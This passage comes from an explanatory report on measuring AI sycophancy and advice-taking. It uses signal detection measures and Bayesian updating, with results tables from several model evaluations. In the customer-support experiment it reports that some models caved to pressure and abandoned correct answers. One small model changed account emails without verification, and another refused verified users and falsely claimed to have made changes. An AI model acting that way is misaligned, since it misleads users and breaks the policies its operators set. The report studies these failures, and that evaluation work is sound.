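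The other explanation is that the peers gave no reasons. A bare answer may be enough to lower a model's confidence in its own answer, but it gives the model no way to check the new one. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* tested corrections that came with evidence, such as a Wikipedia paragraph or a worked solution, and a harmful challenge that named a wrong answer without evidence. The results are averages over four datasets.

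| Model | Right answers lost to an unsupported challenge | Wrong answers corrected by evidence | Corrected when the user presents the evidence as their own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models were still easier to mislead than to correct, even though only the corrections came with evidence. Qwen3-8B was much easier to correct. The evidence was not always easy to use, and on questions about common misconceptions, no model corrected more than 17.1% of its errors when given a reference note. The test also changes two things at once, because the bad advice names an answer while the good advice may only imply one. Measuring how much reasons matter would require giving both good and bad advice with and without reasons.

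Together, these results show that many small models are poor at telling good advice from bad. They don't establish that models in general are easier to mislead than to correct.

### Authority labels and reasoning prompts

Qu and colleagues also gave one of the six peers a title such as "team leader" or "research director". In the mixed condition, the title raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial revision from 32.7% to 30.4%. When the peers were unanimous, it raised both rates by 2 to 3 percentage points.

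Titles had a larger effect when titled and untitled peers disagreed. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, the share of cases in which models switched to the titled peers' answer rose by about 30 percentage points when that answer was correct and 28 when it was wrong. The titled peers also became the majority, so their titles can't account for the whole rise. Still, the models responded almost equally to good and bad advice.

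The researchers then tried two common prompts intended to improve reasoning. In one, they told the model to think step by step before each answer. In the other, they asked it to reflect on the conversation after seeing the peers' responses and revise its answer if necessary.

| Prompt | Harmful revision, all peers wrong | Beneficial revision, all peers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 52.7% |
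| Think step by step | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| Reflect, then revise | 41.2% | 33.4% |

Each prompt prevented many harmful revisions, but also many beneficial ones. When prompted to reason step by step, models kept a wrong first answer in 50.3% of cases where all the peers were correct, compared with 27.4% without the prompt. Qu and colleagues suggest that a model's written reasoning, which stays in the conversation, makes it stick to its first answer. But the models also reasoned before giving that answer, so the questions they still got wrong may have been harder than the ones they got wrong without the prompt.

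Reflection was a little more selective than it appears from the final rates. In runs without titles, models returned to their original answer after 41.1% of the harmful revisions caused by unanimous wrong peers and 27.7% of the beneficial revisions that followed unanimous correct ones. Yet both rates in the table fell by more than a third. This is probably because some models switched to a third answer, which was wrong if they had just been corrected and usually still wrong if they had just been misled.

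### Correction selectivity in SycoBench-600

Several larger models do better. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested seven assistants released between 2023 and 2025 on 600 four-option questions from eight subject areas. When a model's first answer was right, a simulated user expressed doubt, cited an authority who disagreed or suggested a wrong option, each in a separate conversation. When the first answer was wrong, the user suggested the correct option. Each type of feedback came in three wordings.

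Sinha combines the responses to the two kinds of suggestion in one score:

correction selectivity = beneficial revision rate after a correct suggestion − harmful revision rate after a wrong suggestion

The first term is H. The second is slightly broader than F because it also counts moves to a third answer. A model scores 0 points if it accepts every suggestion or none, and a perfect advisee scores 100.

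In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) recalculated the scores from Sinha's published records, leaving out 45 questions with ambiguous or duplicate options. They also ran three small open-weight models, the last three in the table, on all 600 questions.

| Model | First answers right | Harmful revision | H | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.9% | 19.4% | 82.2% | 62.8 |
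| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3% | 4.7% | 59.0% | 54.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.9% | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.7% | 9.9% | 43.4% | 33.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.1% | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.2% | 62.2% | 75.6% | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5% | 24.9% | 70.5% | 45.6 |
| Gemma3-4B | 65.1% | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 68.5% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

All seven assistants accepted good suggestions more readily than bad ones, which is further evidence against the idea that models are generally easier to mislead than to help. A lone user also has less influence than six unanimous peers, so the models may not be the only reason these results differ from Qu and colleagues'.

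A test that used only wrong suggestions would rank GPT-4o-mini first, because it gave up just 3.9% of its right answers. But it left more than two thirds of its errors uncorrected when the user supplied the right answer. Its first answer was right in 79.1% of runs, but it started with the right answer and kept it under all three kinds of pressure (wrong suggestions, doubt and a cited authority) in only 29.8% of all runs. Because wrong suggestions changed so few right answers, doubt or a cited authority must have changed its answer in at least 58% of the runs that started with a right one.

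Selectivity has a weakness of its own, because models that behave very differently can get similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku are only 2 points apart, although Gemini rarely gave up a right answer and Haiku accepted almost every correction. Which one is more useful depends on the advice. If four in five suggestions are good and the rest are bad, these rates would leave Haiku with the right answer in 90% of cases and Gemini in 66%. If four in five are bad, Haiku would end up right in 62% and Gemini in 88%. A tester should therefore publish both rates alongside any combined score. (The measures d′ and c, introduced in the next section, separate discrimination from readiness to switch.)

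The top of the ranking is also uncertain. Gemini's first answer was wrong in only 78 of 1,665 runs, so the 95% interval for its selectivity is wide, from 32 to 71 points when Nee and colleagues allow for similar questions. The interval for GPT-4o is 64 to 79 points.

Gemma3-4B made the same decision under all three wordings of a correct suggestion in only 7.8% of cases, so its H of 35.8% could be quite different with other wordings. The models also had to reply with a single letter, and short replies hid many corrections in Lee's tests. Since every follow-up contains some feedback, the benchmark doesn't show how many answers would have changed without it.

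### The same two rates for people who use AI

Researchers studying how people use AI advice arrived at almost the same two rates. Schemmer and colleagues define relative AI reliance as the share of a person's initially wrong decisions that become right after correct AI advice. This is H with a person as the advisee. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right decisions that the person keeps after incorrect AI advice, which is resistance. Both rates exclude cases where the person and the AI agree from the start.

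In their experiment, about 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict and then decided again. The AI was right on half the reviews. Some participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

| Condition | Relative AI reliance (H) | Relative self-reliance | Bad advice accepted (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 28.1% |
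| Verdict and explanation | 38.9% | 69.5% | 30.5% |

The last column is 100% minus self-reliance, because there were only two possible answers. Without explanations, people accepted good advice 29.6% of the time and bad advice 28.1% of the time, which suggests they were reluctant to change their minds whether the advice was good or bad. Schemmer and colleagues instead interpret the 71.9% self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, the gap between the two acceptance rates grew from 1.5 to 8.3 points, but this is weak evidence of better judgment because the rise in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

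Other experiments show why both rates are necessary. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations led to higher relative AI reliance but lower self-reliance than feature-based ones. In an image classification task with 126 people, *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found the reverse for explanations shown with confidence scores, with participants resisting bad advice better but accepting good advice less often. A study that reported only one rate could present either result as a clear success or a clear failure.

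An overall score can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review, describes this two-rate approach as one of three main views of appropriate reliance. It finds limited research on whether the measures are valid across domains.

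### What developers report

When AI developers release a new model, they publish a system card that describes its capabilities and safety tests. In 2026, Anthropic's cards gave more prominence to sycophancy than to the acceptance of valid corrections. Its June card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This is a useful check that making a model less sycophantic has not made it unpleasant, but it measures tone, so it would not detect a model that politely rejects valid corrections.

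Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, but its executive summary and table of contents mention no measure of how often the models accept valid corrections (H). The headings cover factual hallucinations, misleading users and character traits, among other subjects. If Anthropic measured H, it did not present the result as a main finding.

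Anthropic similarly emphasizes resistance when it writes, on a page about protecting users' well-being, that sycophantic models "tend to abandon correct positions under pressure". A developer that tracked only this failure could make a model more stubborn and record the change as progress. These documents come from one company, so they don't show whether OpenAI, Google or others report both rates.

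## Separating discrimination from readiness to switch

A model can raise H by accepting advice more often, or lower F by accepting it less often, without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sounds and lights, converts H and F into separate measures of discrimination and readiness to switch. Discrimination (d′) is how much more readily the model accepts good advice than bad. Readiness to switch (c) is its overall tendency to accept advice of either kind.

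### A conviction and a threshold

In the theory's simplest task, a person says whether a signal is present. Each trial gives them some amount of evidence, and they say yes if it exceeds their criterion, as a primer in *Beyond detection rate* explains. A yes is a hit if there was a signal and a false alarm if there was none. In an advice test, good advice counts as the signal, so H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate.

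Suppose each piece of advice gives the model some conviction that the adviser is right, and the model switches whenever that conviction exceeds a threshold. ("Conviction" here means whatever makes a switch more likely, and the tester doesn't have to find it inside the model.) Conviction varies from question to question along a bell curve. If the model can partly tell good advice from bad, the curve for good advice is centred at a higher conviction than the curve for bad advice, though the two overlap. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d′. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres is c. A negative c means the model switches on little conviction, and a positive c means it switches only when conviction is high.

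The tester can't see either curve, but H and F show where the threshold cuts them. The function z turns a share of a bell curve into a distance from its centre: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) is about −1 and z(98%) is about 2. (In a spreadsheet, it is NORM.S.INV.) If the curves have their centres at +d′/2 and −d′/2, then:

z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting one line from the other gives d′, and adding them gives c:

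d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½·[z(H) + z(F)]

The hypothetical Model A, which accepted 90% of good advice and 10% of bad, has a d′ of 2.6 and a c of 0. Model B, which accepted half of each, scores 0 on both.

The next table shows one model, with a d′ of 1.5, at three different thresholds.

| Threshold (c) | H | F | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 96% | 60% | 36 points |
| 0 | 77% | 23% | 55 points |
| +1 | 40% | 4% | 36 points |

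A developer could move the threshold from −1 to +1 and report that the model now accepts 4% of bad advice instead of 60%, even though it would be no better at telling good advice from bad and would reject most good advice. SycoBench-600 uses correction selectivity, which is roughly H − F and so also changes with the threshold. That is how Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku could get nearly the same selectivity in that benchmark with very different thresholds (c is about +0.7 for Gemini and −1.4 for Claude, if harmful revision stands in for F).

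### A model that rarely switches can still judge badly

Qu and colleagues provide a real example with four small models that they exposed to six unanimous peers. The table uses the models' rates from the runs without job titles.

| Model | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.2% | 95.5% | 0.4 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% | 79.6% | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.9% | 61.3% | −0.5 | 0.0 |
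| Gemma-2-9B | 5.0% | 18.4% | −0.7 | +1.3 |

Gemma-2-9B switched least but had the worst discrimination. Its negative d′ means that it gave up right answers more readily than it accepted corrections. Qwen2.5-7B followed its peers almost every time but was slightly better at telling good advice from bad, although its d′ of 0.4 is still poor.

The gap between H and F is wider for Mistral-7B (21 points) than for Gemma-2-9B (13 points), but Gemma has the higher d′ because a percentage point counts for more near 0% or 100%. On a bell curve, Gemma's step from 5% to 18% is longer than Mistral's step from 40% to 61%.

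These scores need two corrections that can't be made from the published rates. F here is the harmful revision rate, which also counts moves to answers that no peer had given, so the true F is lower and the true d′ higher. For Gemma's d′ to reach zero, nearly three quarters of its harmful revisions would have to be such moves. That seems unlikely, though some are plausible, since Gemma changed 9.1% of its answers even when all six peers said they were unsure.

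The other problem is that the questions behind H are probably harder for the model than those behind F. A model may reject a correct answer because the question is too hard for it, in which case better judgment about advisers would not help. A negative d′ therefore doesn't prove that a model prefers bad advice to good.

### Seven models under pressure

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) used d′ and c to compare seven models from four companies: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, and three sizes of Mistral's Ministral 3. Llama 3.3 is from 2024 and the rest are from 2025 or 2026.

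The researchers asked each model about 1,860 questions in law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics. They asked each question four times and kept it only if all four answers agreed. From these they took up to 150 questions that the model got right and 150 that it got wrong. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer on the first set and for the correct one on the second, using the same sentences for both. There were four kinds of pressure:

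- Plain disagreement, such as "That's wrong", in some cases after the user had stated an identity such as "manager".
- Claimed authority, from working in the field to being one of its recognised authorities.
- A citation, which names a textbook but doesn't report its contents. The textbook was real if the user was right and invented if the user was wrong.
- Repetition of "No, the answer is X", up to five times.

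None of these kinds of pressure gave the model a reason it could check. As a control, the user asked the model to double-check its answer. Every kind of pressure produced more concessions than the control in every model.

| Model | F, plain | H, plain | d′, plain | c, plain | d′, citation | c, citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 2.8% | 39.5% | 1.63 | +1.08 | 1.58 | +0.28 |
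| GPT-6 Luna | 4.0% | 46.0% | 1.64 | +0.92 | 1.50 | +0.32 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.7% | 83.0% | 0.89 | −0.51 | 0.32 | −0.93 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 55.5% | 83.9% | 0.85 | −0.56 | 0.44 | −1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.3% | 79.1% | 0.68 | −0.47 | −0.45 | −1.66 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74.0% | 89.6% | 0.62 | −0.95 | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.8% | 99.1% | too near 100% | too near 100% | too near 100% | too near 100% |

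The GPT-6 models discriminated best, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 under all four kinds of pressure. Their readiness to switch, measured by c, varied much more. For Luna Pro, c ranged from +1.08 under plain disagreement to −0.07 under repetition, while d′ stayed between 1.58 and 1.72. Despite discriminating well, both models rejected more than half of the valid corrections when the user simply disagreed.

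Under every kind of pressure, the Ministral models and DeepSeek had a d′ below 0.9 and a negative c. Llama conceded in 96% to 100% of conversations whether the user was right or wrong, though it changed only 4% of its right answers when asked to double-check. Larger models don't always resist pressure better, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama gave in more often than the 3-billion-parameter Ministral.

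### Citations and stronger wording

Citations made five of the seven models readier to concede than plain disagreement did. Ministral 3B showed no such effect, and Llama was already so ready to concede that no increase could be measured. The table overstates the shift because its figures for plain disagreement include conversations in which the user stated an identity. With those conversations excluded, citations lowered c by between 0.23 (GPT-6 Luna) and 0.93 (DeepSeek).

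Citations also reduced discrimination in DeepSeek and all three Ministral models. DeepSeek accepted 97.3% of wrong answers that came with an invented textbook and 92.7% of right answers that came with a real one. The design should have made discrimination easier, because a model that recognised the real textbooks could have used them as a clue. Since real textbooks were cited only for right answers, the test can't show how a model would respond to one cited for a wrong answer.

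Stronger wording did little to increase concessions. Four human raters scored how much pressure each statement put on the recipient, and only Ministral 14B conceded more as this score rose. In the GPT-6 models, each extra point roughly halved the odds of a concession. This may be because a user who claims to be a leading authority and gives no reasons sounds less credible than one who merely disagrees. When the pressure rose over several turns, models were most likely to give in on the first turn.

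The researchers also asked each model afterwards whether the user's message had changed its answer. Most models that had given in answered yes. Ministral 8B answered no in about 30% of the cases in which it had abandoned a right answer, and Ministral 14B did so in 16%. This measure is the least reliable in the study, because human coders often disagreed about the explanations and some models misread the question.

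### An instruction to ask for evidence

Basta and colleagues then tried to improve the models' judgment with an instruction they call evidence-gated revision. Under this instruction, a model should re-check its answer when the user insists, claims expertise or appeals to other people's opinions, but change the answer only if the re-check or a specific argument supports the change. If the user gives no reason, the model should ask for one. They tested three models with this instruction, with a generic warning not to simply agree with the user, and with no special instruction. The table shows the results for claimed authority.

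| Model | Instruction | F | H | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | None | 6.7% | 60.8% | 1.75 | +0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Ask for evidence | 0.7% | 31.9% | 1.86 | +1.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 97.3% | 98.6% | too near 100% | too near 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Generic warning | 78.7% | 96.5% | 0.98 | −1.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ask for evidence | 10.7% | 38.0% | 0.93 | +0.77 |
| Ministral 3 3B | None | 62.0% | 87.6% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
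| Ministral 3 3B | Ask for evidence | 78.0% | 86.7% | 0.33 | −0.93 |

The instruction cut Llama's F from 97% to 11%, but it also blocked most of the model's corrections, and discrimination was no better than with the generic warning. Under citation pressure, the instruction beat both alternatives, with a d′ of 1.25 against 0.33 for the warning. That was the only improvement to pass the paper's statistical tests, and some of Llama's gain over its uninstructed state may come from its switching rates moving away from the ceiling, where d′ is hard to measure. For GPT-6 Luna, the instruction mainly raised the threshold for switching, and under plain disagreement it lowered d′ by 0.37. Ministral 3B became easier to mislead with claims of authority.

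The test was hard for this instruction because the simulated user never gave an argument and never replied when a model asked for one. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly could correct only the errors it found on its own. In practice, users who are right can often explain why. The instruction didn't help models judge bare assertions, but it might still help them judge reasons. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) examines a different decision, whether to refuse a harmful request, and reports the pattern its title describes.

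### From answers to actions

A model that gives up a right answer in an exam question might also take a forbidden action when a user insists. Basta and colleagues tested this with customer-support agents. A user asked the agent to change the email address on an account. The agent's policy allowed this only if a system message reported that the user had passed verification. The message reported a valid code, an invalid code or no attempt at verification. The user then pressured the agent, sometimes by claiming that other people agreed. Each model had 960 conversations without valid verification and 480 with it.

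Five of the seven models never made the change without valid verification, and they carried out at least 98% of the verified requests. Llama and DeepSeek were among the five, although Llama had abandoned almost every right answer under pressure. Yielding on answers therefore did not predict policy violations in these models.

The two smallest models failed in different ways. Ministral 3B changed the address in 12.9% of conversations with no verification attempt and in 3.1% of those with an invalid code. Most of its violations followed a claim of authority. Ministral 8B rarely made a forbidden change, but it refused half of the verified users. In 20% of verified cases, it told the user that it had changed the address when it had not.

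However, the two experiments differ in more than whether they test answers or actions. The support agent could read the deciding fact in a message that its instructions called authoritative, while the model answering exam questions had only its own reasoning and the user's word. Llama may give in when it has nothing firm to rely on and hold its position when it has a clear rule. All the support conversations used one simple scenario, and so few models broke the policy that the experiment was unlikely to find a relation between the two kinds of yielding. A harder task, in which the agent has to work out whether the policy allows an action, might give a different result.

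### What the rates are worth in accuracy

Neither d′ nor c shows whether advice leaves a model better off. To work that out, a tester can extend Lee's rule for the effect of a challenge to allow for how often the model gets each kind of advice. Let p be the model's initial accuracy, g the chance that it gets good advice when it is wrong, and b the chance that it gets bad advice when it is right. Then:

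gain in accuracy = (1 − p)·g·H − p·b·F

The first term counts corrected errors and the second counts lost right answers. Suppose p = 0.8, g = 0.6, H = 0.7 and F = 0.3. If b = 0.1, the gain is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.084 − 0.024, or 6.0 points. If b = 0.5, the second term grows to 0.12 and the model loses 3.6 points. Advice stops helping at b = 0.35.

The formula gives a surprising result for two of the models above, with their rates under plain disagreement and the same assumed values of p and g.

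| Model | Gain if b = 0.1 | Gain if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | +5.2 points | +3.9 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +5.1 points | −12.6 points |

DeepSeek is much worse than Luna at telling good advice from bad, but it gains as much when bad advice is rare because it accepts far more corrections. When bad advice is more common, this readiness to switch does great damage.

The formula assumes that a model keeps its right answer when the adviser agrees, but some small models don't. If the model sometimes moves to a third answer, F should be the harmful revision rate. A tester should also measure g and b in the setting where people will use the model. If the adviser tends to make the same mistakes as the model, g will be low even for an accurate adviser.

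### Where the threshold should be

For a given d′, the formula also shows which threshold is best. Raising the threshold a little prevents some harmful revisions and blocks some corrections. The best position is where these effects balance. For two bell curves with equal spreads, this gives:

ideal c = ln[k·p·b / ((1 − p)·g)] / d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and k is how bad it is to give up a right answer relative to missing a correction. If all errors are equally bad, k is 1.

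The ideal c depends on b. The model in the worked example has a d′ of 1.05 and a c of 0. When b = 0.1, its ideal c is −0.39, so it should switch a little more readily, but this would raise its gain only from 6.0 to 6.3 points. When b = 0.5, its ideal c is +1.15. At that c, it would accept only 27% of good advice and 5% of bad advice, and would gain 1.3 points instead of losing 3.6.

Unequal penalties for errors work in the same way. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of someone who looks at the sky each morning and decides whether to drive or cycle to work. They can err by driving on a dry day or by cycling in the rain. If they mind the second error much more, they should drive at the first sign of cloud.

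A medical assistant faces a similar choice when a user objects to its warning that a dose is dangerous. Dropping a correct warning could poison a patient, while keeping a mistaken one might lead to a phone call to a pharmacist. If the tester treats the first error as five times as bad as the second, k is 5. With b = 0.1, the ideal c is then +1.15, the same as when bad advice was five times as common and all errors counted equally.

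A model that discriminates poorly needs a more extreme threshold. With a d′ of 0.4 instead of 1.05, the ideal c in that example would be +3.0, so the model should ignore almost all advice. If good advice were much more common, the same model should follow almost all advice.

People who take advice from AI often need to switch more readily. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6. The AI was right in most of the disagreements, so the ideal c is about −1.1. By the formula, people gained about 4.5 points from the advice and would have gained 8 by always following it.

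Berger and colleagues propose that when a person and the AI disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer should break the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.5, barely higher than that of people who saw the advice. The advantage in the pooled figures comes mostly from a lower threshold for siding with the AI, though Berger and colleagues also blame people's poor discrimination.

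### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the same two failings without assuming bell curves. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the person's answer and the AI's. (This is a different team from the Guo and colleagues who measured switching on unstable questions.)

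Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right each time. The available information gives the AI an 80% chance of being right on 60 of the questions and a 30% chance on the other 40. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the 60 and the person on the 40, and expects 76 correct answers.

Now suppose the person follows the AI on half of the questions in each group and gets 50 right. Someone who could follow the AI only 50 times, but chose the best 50, would get 70. The loss of 26 answers then has two parts:

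- Reliance loss is 76 − 70 = 6 answers. It comes from following the AI too seldom or too often.
- Discrimination loss is 70 − 50 = 20 answers. It comes from following the AI on the wrong questions.

To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the largest possible gain from combining the two parties. Here that gain is 16 answers over the 60 that always following the AI would yield.

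They applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI of similar accuracy. Explanations of the AI's answers had not improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more than they should have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Making people more sceptical would therefore have helped little, and an explanation would have to help them see when the AI was likely to be wrong.

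The method is fairer than d′ in one respect, because it penalizes an advisee only for mistakes that the available information could have prevented. This is close to the strategy grading described by Fok and Weld. But it requires estimating the AI's chance of being right on each question, which is very hard when every question is different. The main analysis assumes the ideal decision-maker knew the recorded outcomes, which overstates how well an ideal decision-maker could do. Guo and colleagues checked their conclusions by grouping similar questions, and they held.

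### Rates near 0 or 100%

At 0% and 100%, z is infinite, so d′ and c don't exist. A standard remedy is to add half a case to each count:

corrected rate = (cases accepted + 0.5) / (all cases + 1)

If a model accepts bad advice in 150 cases out of 150, the corrected F is 99.7% and z is about 2.7. The correction makes the calculation possible, but the result is still unreliable because small changes in a rate near 100% have a large effect on z. Raising a rate from 98% to 99% changes z by 0.27, while raising it from 50% to 51% changes z by only 0.03.

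d′ can be misleading when both rates are close to 100%, as Llama's results in Basta and colleagues' test show. Under repetition, Llama gave up all 150 of its right answers and accepted every correction but one. The corrected d′ is −0.40, with a 95% interval from −0.74 to −0.01. Taken at face value, that is significant evidence that Llama prefers bad advice, but it depends entirely on the one conversation in which Llama rejected a correction. Basta and colleagues rightly call such estimates uninterpretable. A tester who gets rates this extreme should report only H and F, or weaken the pressure until the rates are no longer close to 100%.

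### Unequal spreads

The formulas also assume that conviction varies equally after good and bad advice. Basta and colleagues did not test this assumption. If it is false, d′ can change even when only the threshold has moved.

Suppose conviction after bad advice has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and conviction after good advice has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.67. With a threshold at 0, H is 82% and F is 50%, which gives a d′ of 0.9. If an instruction raises the threshold to 1.5, H falls to 50% and F to 7%, and d′ rises to 1.5. The instruction only made the model less ready to switch, but the higher d′ could be mistaken for better judgment.

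Researchers can check the assumption by measuring H and F at several thresholds and plotting z(H) against z(F). The slope of the line, s, is 1 if the spreads are equal and below 1 if conviction varies more after good advice. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) gives an index that allows for the difference:

dₐ = √[2 / (1 + s²)] · [z(H) − s·z(F)]

In the example, s is 0.6 and dₐ is 1.09 at both thresholds.

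The assumption of equal spreads fails in a related setting. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured how well the probabilities three small models assigned to their own answers separated right answers from wrong ones. The slopes were all below 1, and were between about 0.5 and 0.65 in the two models trained to follow instructions. These tests involved no adviser, so the slopes for advice could differ. The published rates for the GPT-6 models allow a rough check. Across the four kinds of pressure, z(H) and z(F) lie along lines with slopes of about 0.9 for Luna and 1.0 for Luna Pro. That fits equal spreads, but the evidence is weak because it uses four points per model and assumes that the kind of pressure changes only the threshold.

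### Comparing thresholds between tests

A value of c is meaningful only within one test, because its zero point is the midpoint between two curves that depend on the questions and the advice. For example, a model might have a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0. If the tester makes the bad advice more plausible, raising the model's conviction after bad advice by half a standard deviation, F rises from 23% to 40%. d′ falls to 1.0, as it should, but c also falls to −0.25, which makes the model seem readier to switch even though its threshold hasn't moved.

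Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, when they studied whether models know when to act. Their solution, a test called FlipAct, scores each question by how strongly the evidence favours acting. For example, a humidifier helps a very dry room but harms a dangerously wet one. Helpful and unhelpful actions divide at a score of zero for every model, so the models' thresholds are comparable. They also shifted several models' thresholds, by altering internal activity or by further training, without a significant change in discrimination.

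An advice test could use the same idea by grading how strongly each piece of advice deserves to be accepted, for example by the adviser's known accuracy. Until testers have such a scale, they can compare c between models that took the same test, or between two versions of one model, but not between benchmarks.

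## Scoring changes in confidence

H and F count only whether the model's answer changed. A model whose confidence in its answer drops from 95% to 55% after an objection has kept the answer, so these rates score it the same as a model that ignored the objection. A model whose confidence drops from 52% to 48% counts as having switched, although its confidence hardly changed.

A tester who records the model's confidence before and after the advice can see these differences. If the tester also knows how often the adviser is right, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the confidence the model should end up with, then check whether the model changed its confidence too much or too little.

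### The ideal change

Suppose a model is 70% sure of answer A on a question with two possible answers, and an adviser who is right 80% of the time recommends B. Out of 100 questions on which the model is 70% sure, it is right on 70, and the adviser gets 14 of those wrong. The model is wrong on the other 30, and the adviser gets 24 of those right. The two therefore disagree on 38 questions, and the model is right on 14 of them, so its confidence in A should fall to 36.8%.

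The calculation is shorter with odds. If r is the adviser's accuracy, then after a disagreement:

odds of the model's answer = odds before the advice × (1 − r) / r

In the example, if the adviser disagrees, the odds are 70/30 × 20/80 = 7/12, which is again a probability of 36.8%. If the adviser agrees, the second fraction becomes 80/20, and the odds rise to 70/30 × 80/20 = 28/3, a probability of 90.3%.

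Now suppose the model's confidence in A falls to 15% instead. It has dropped by 55 points when it should have dropped by 33.2, so the change is 1.66 times the ideal. The tester can also compare log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. These started at 0.85, should have fallen to −0.54 and actually fell to −1.73, which gives the advice a weight of 1.86. On this scale 1 is ideal and 0 means that the model ignored the advice. (In the weight of advice used for numerical estimates, 1 means that the person adopted the advice completely.)

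The two scores can differ a lot. The next table shows cases where the adviser with 80% accuracy disagrees with a model that always gives advice a log-odds weight of 2.

| Confidence before | Ideal confidence after | Actual confidence after | Change in probability, relative to ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 23.4% | 7.1% | 1.5 times |
| 70% | 36.8% | 12.7% | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.6 times |
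| 99% | 96.1% | 86.1% | 4.5 times |

The model overreacts in the same way in every row, but its overreaction looks three times worse in the last row than in the first when measured in probability. Log-odds are better for comparing questions because the ideal change is the same size whatever the starting confidence.

Bayes' rule also implies that, on a two-answer question, the model should switch to the adviser's answer if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. A model that is 90% sure should keep its answer when this adviser disagrees, but be much less sure of it.

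The same adviser should get more weight when a question has more options, because a wrong adviser is less likely to pick any particular answer. If the adviser's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, the odds of the recommended answer should rise by a factor of (K − 1)·r / (1 − r), where K is the number of options and r is the adviser's accuracy. For an accuracy of 80%, that factor is 4 with two options and 12 with four.

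### Advisers who make the same mistakes

These calculations assume that the adviser is wrong equally often whether the model is right or wrong. This assumption is often false when both are language models.

Suppose that in the example the model and its adviser are both right on four more of the 100 questions than independence would predict, and both wrong on four more. Each is still right as often as before, but they now disagree on only 30 questions. The model is right on 10 of those, so its confidence should fall to 33.3% when they disagree. When they agree, it should rise only to 85.7%. Shared errors make agreement less informative and strengthen the case for the more accurate party in a disagreement. If the adviser is more accurate than the model, a tester who wrongly assumes independence would therefore conclude that a model that responded correctly had overreacted to opposing advice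 and underreacted to supporting advice.

### An experiment with a hidden first answer

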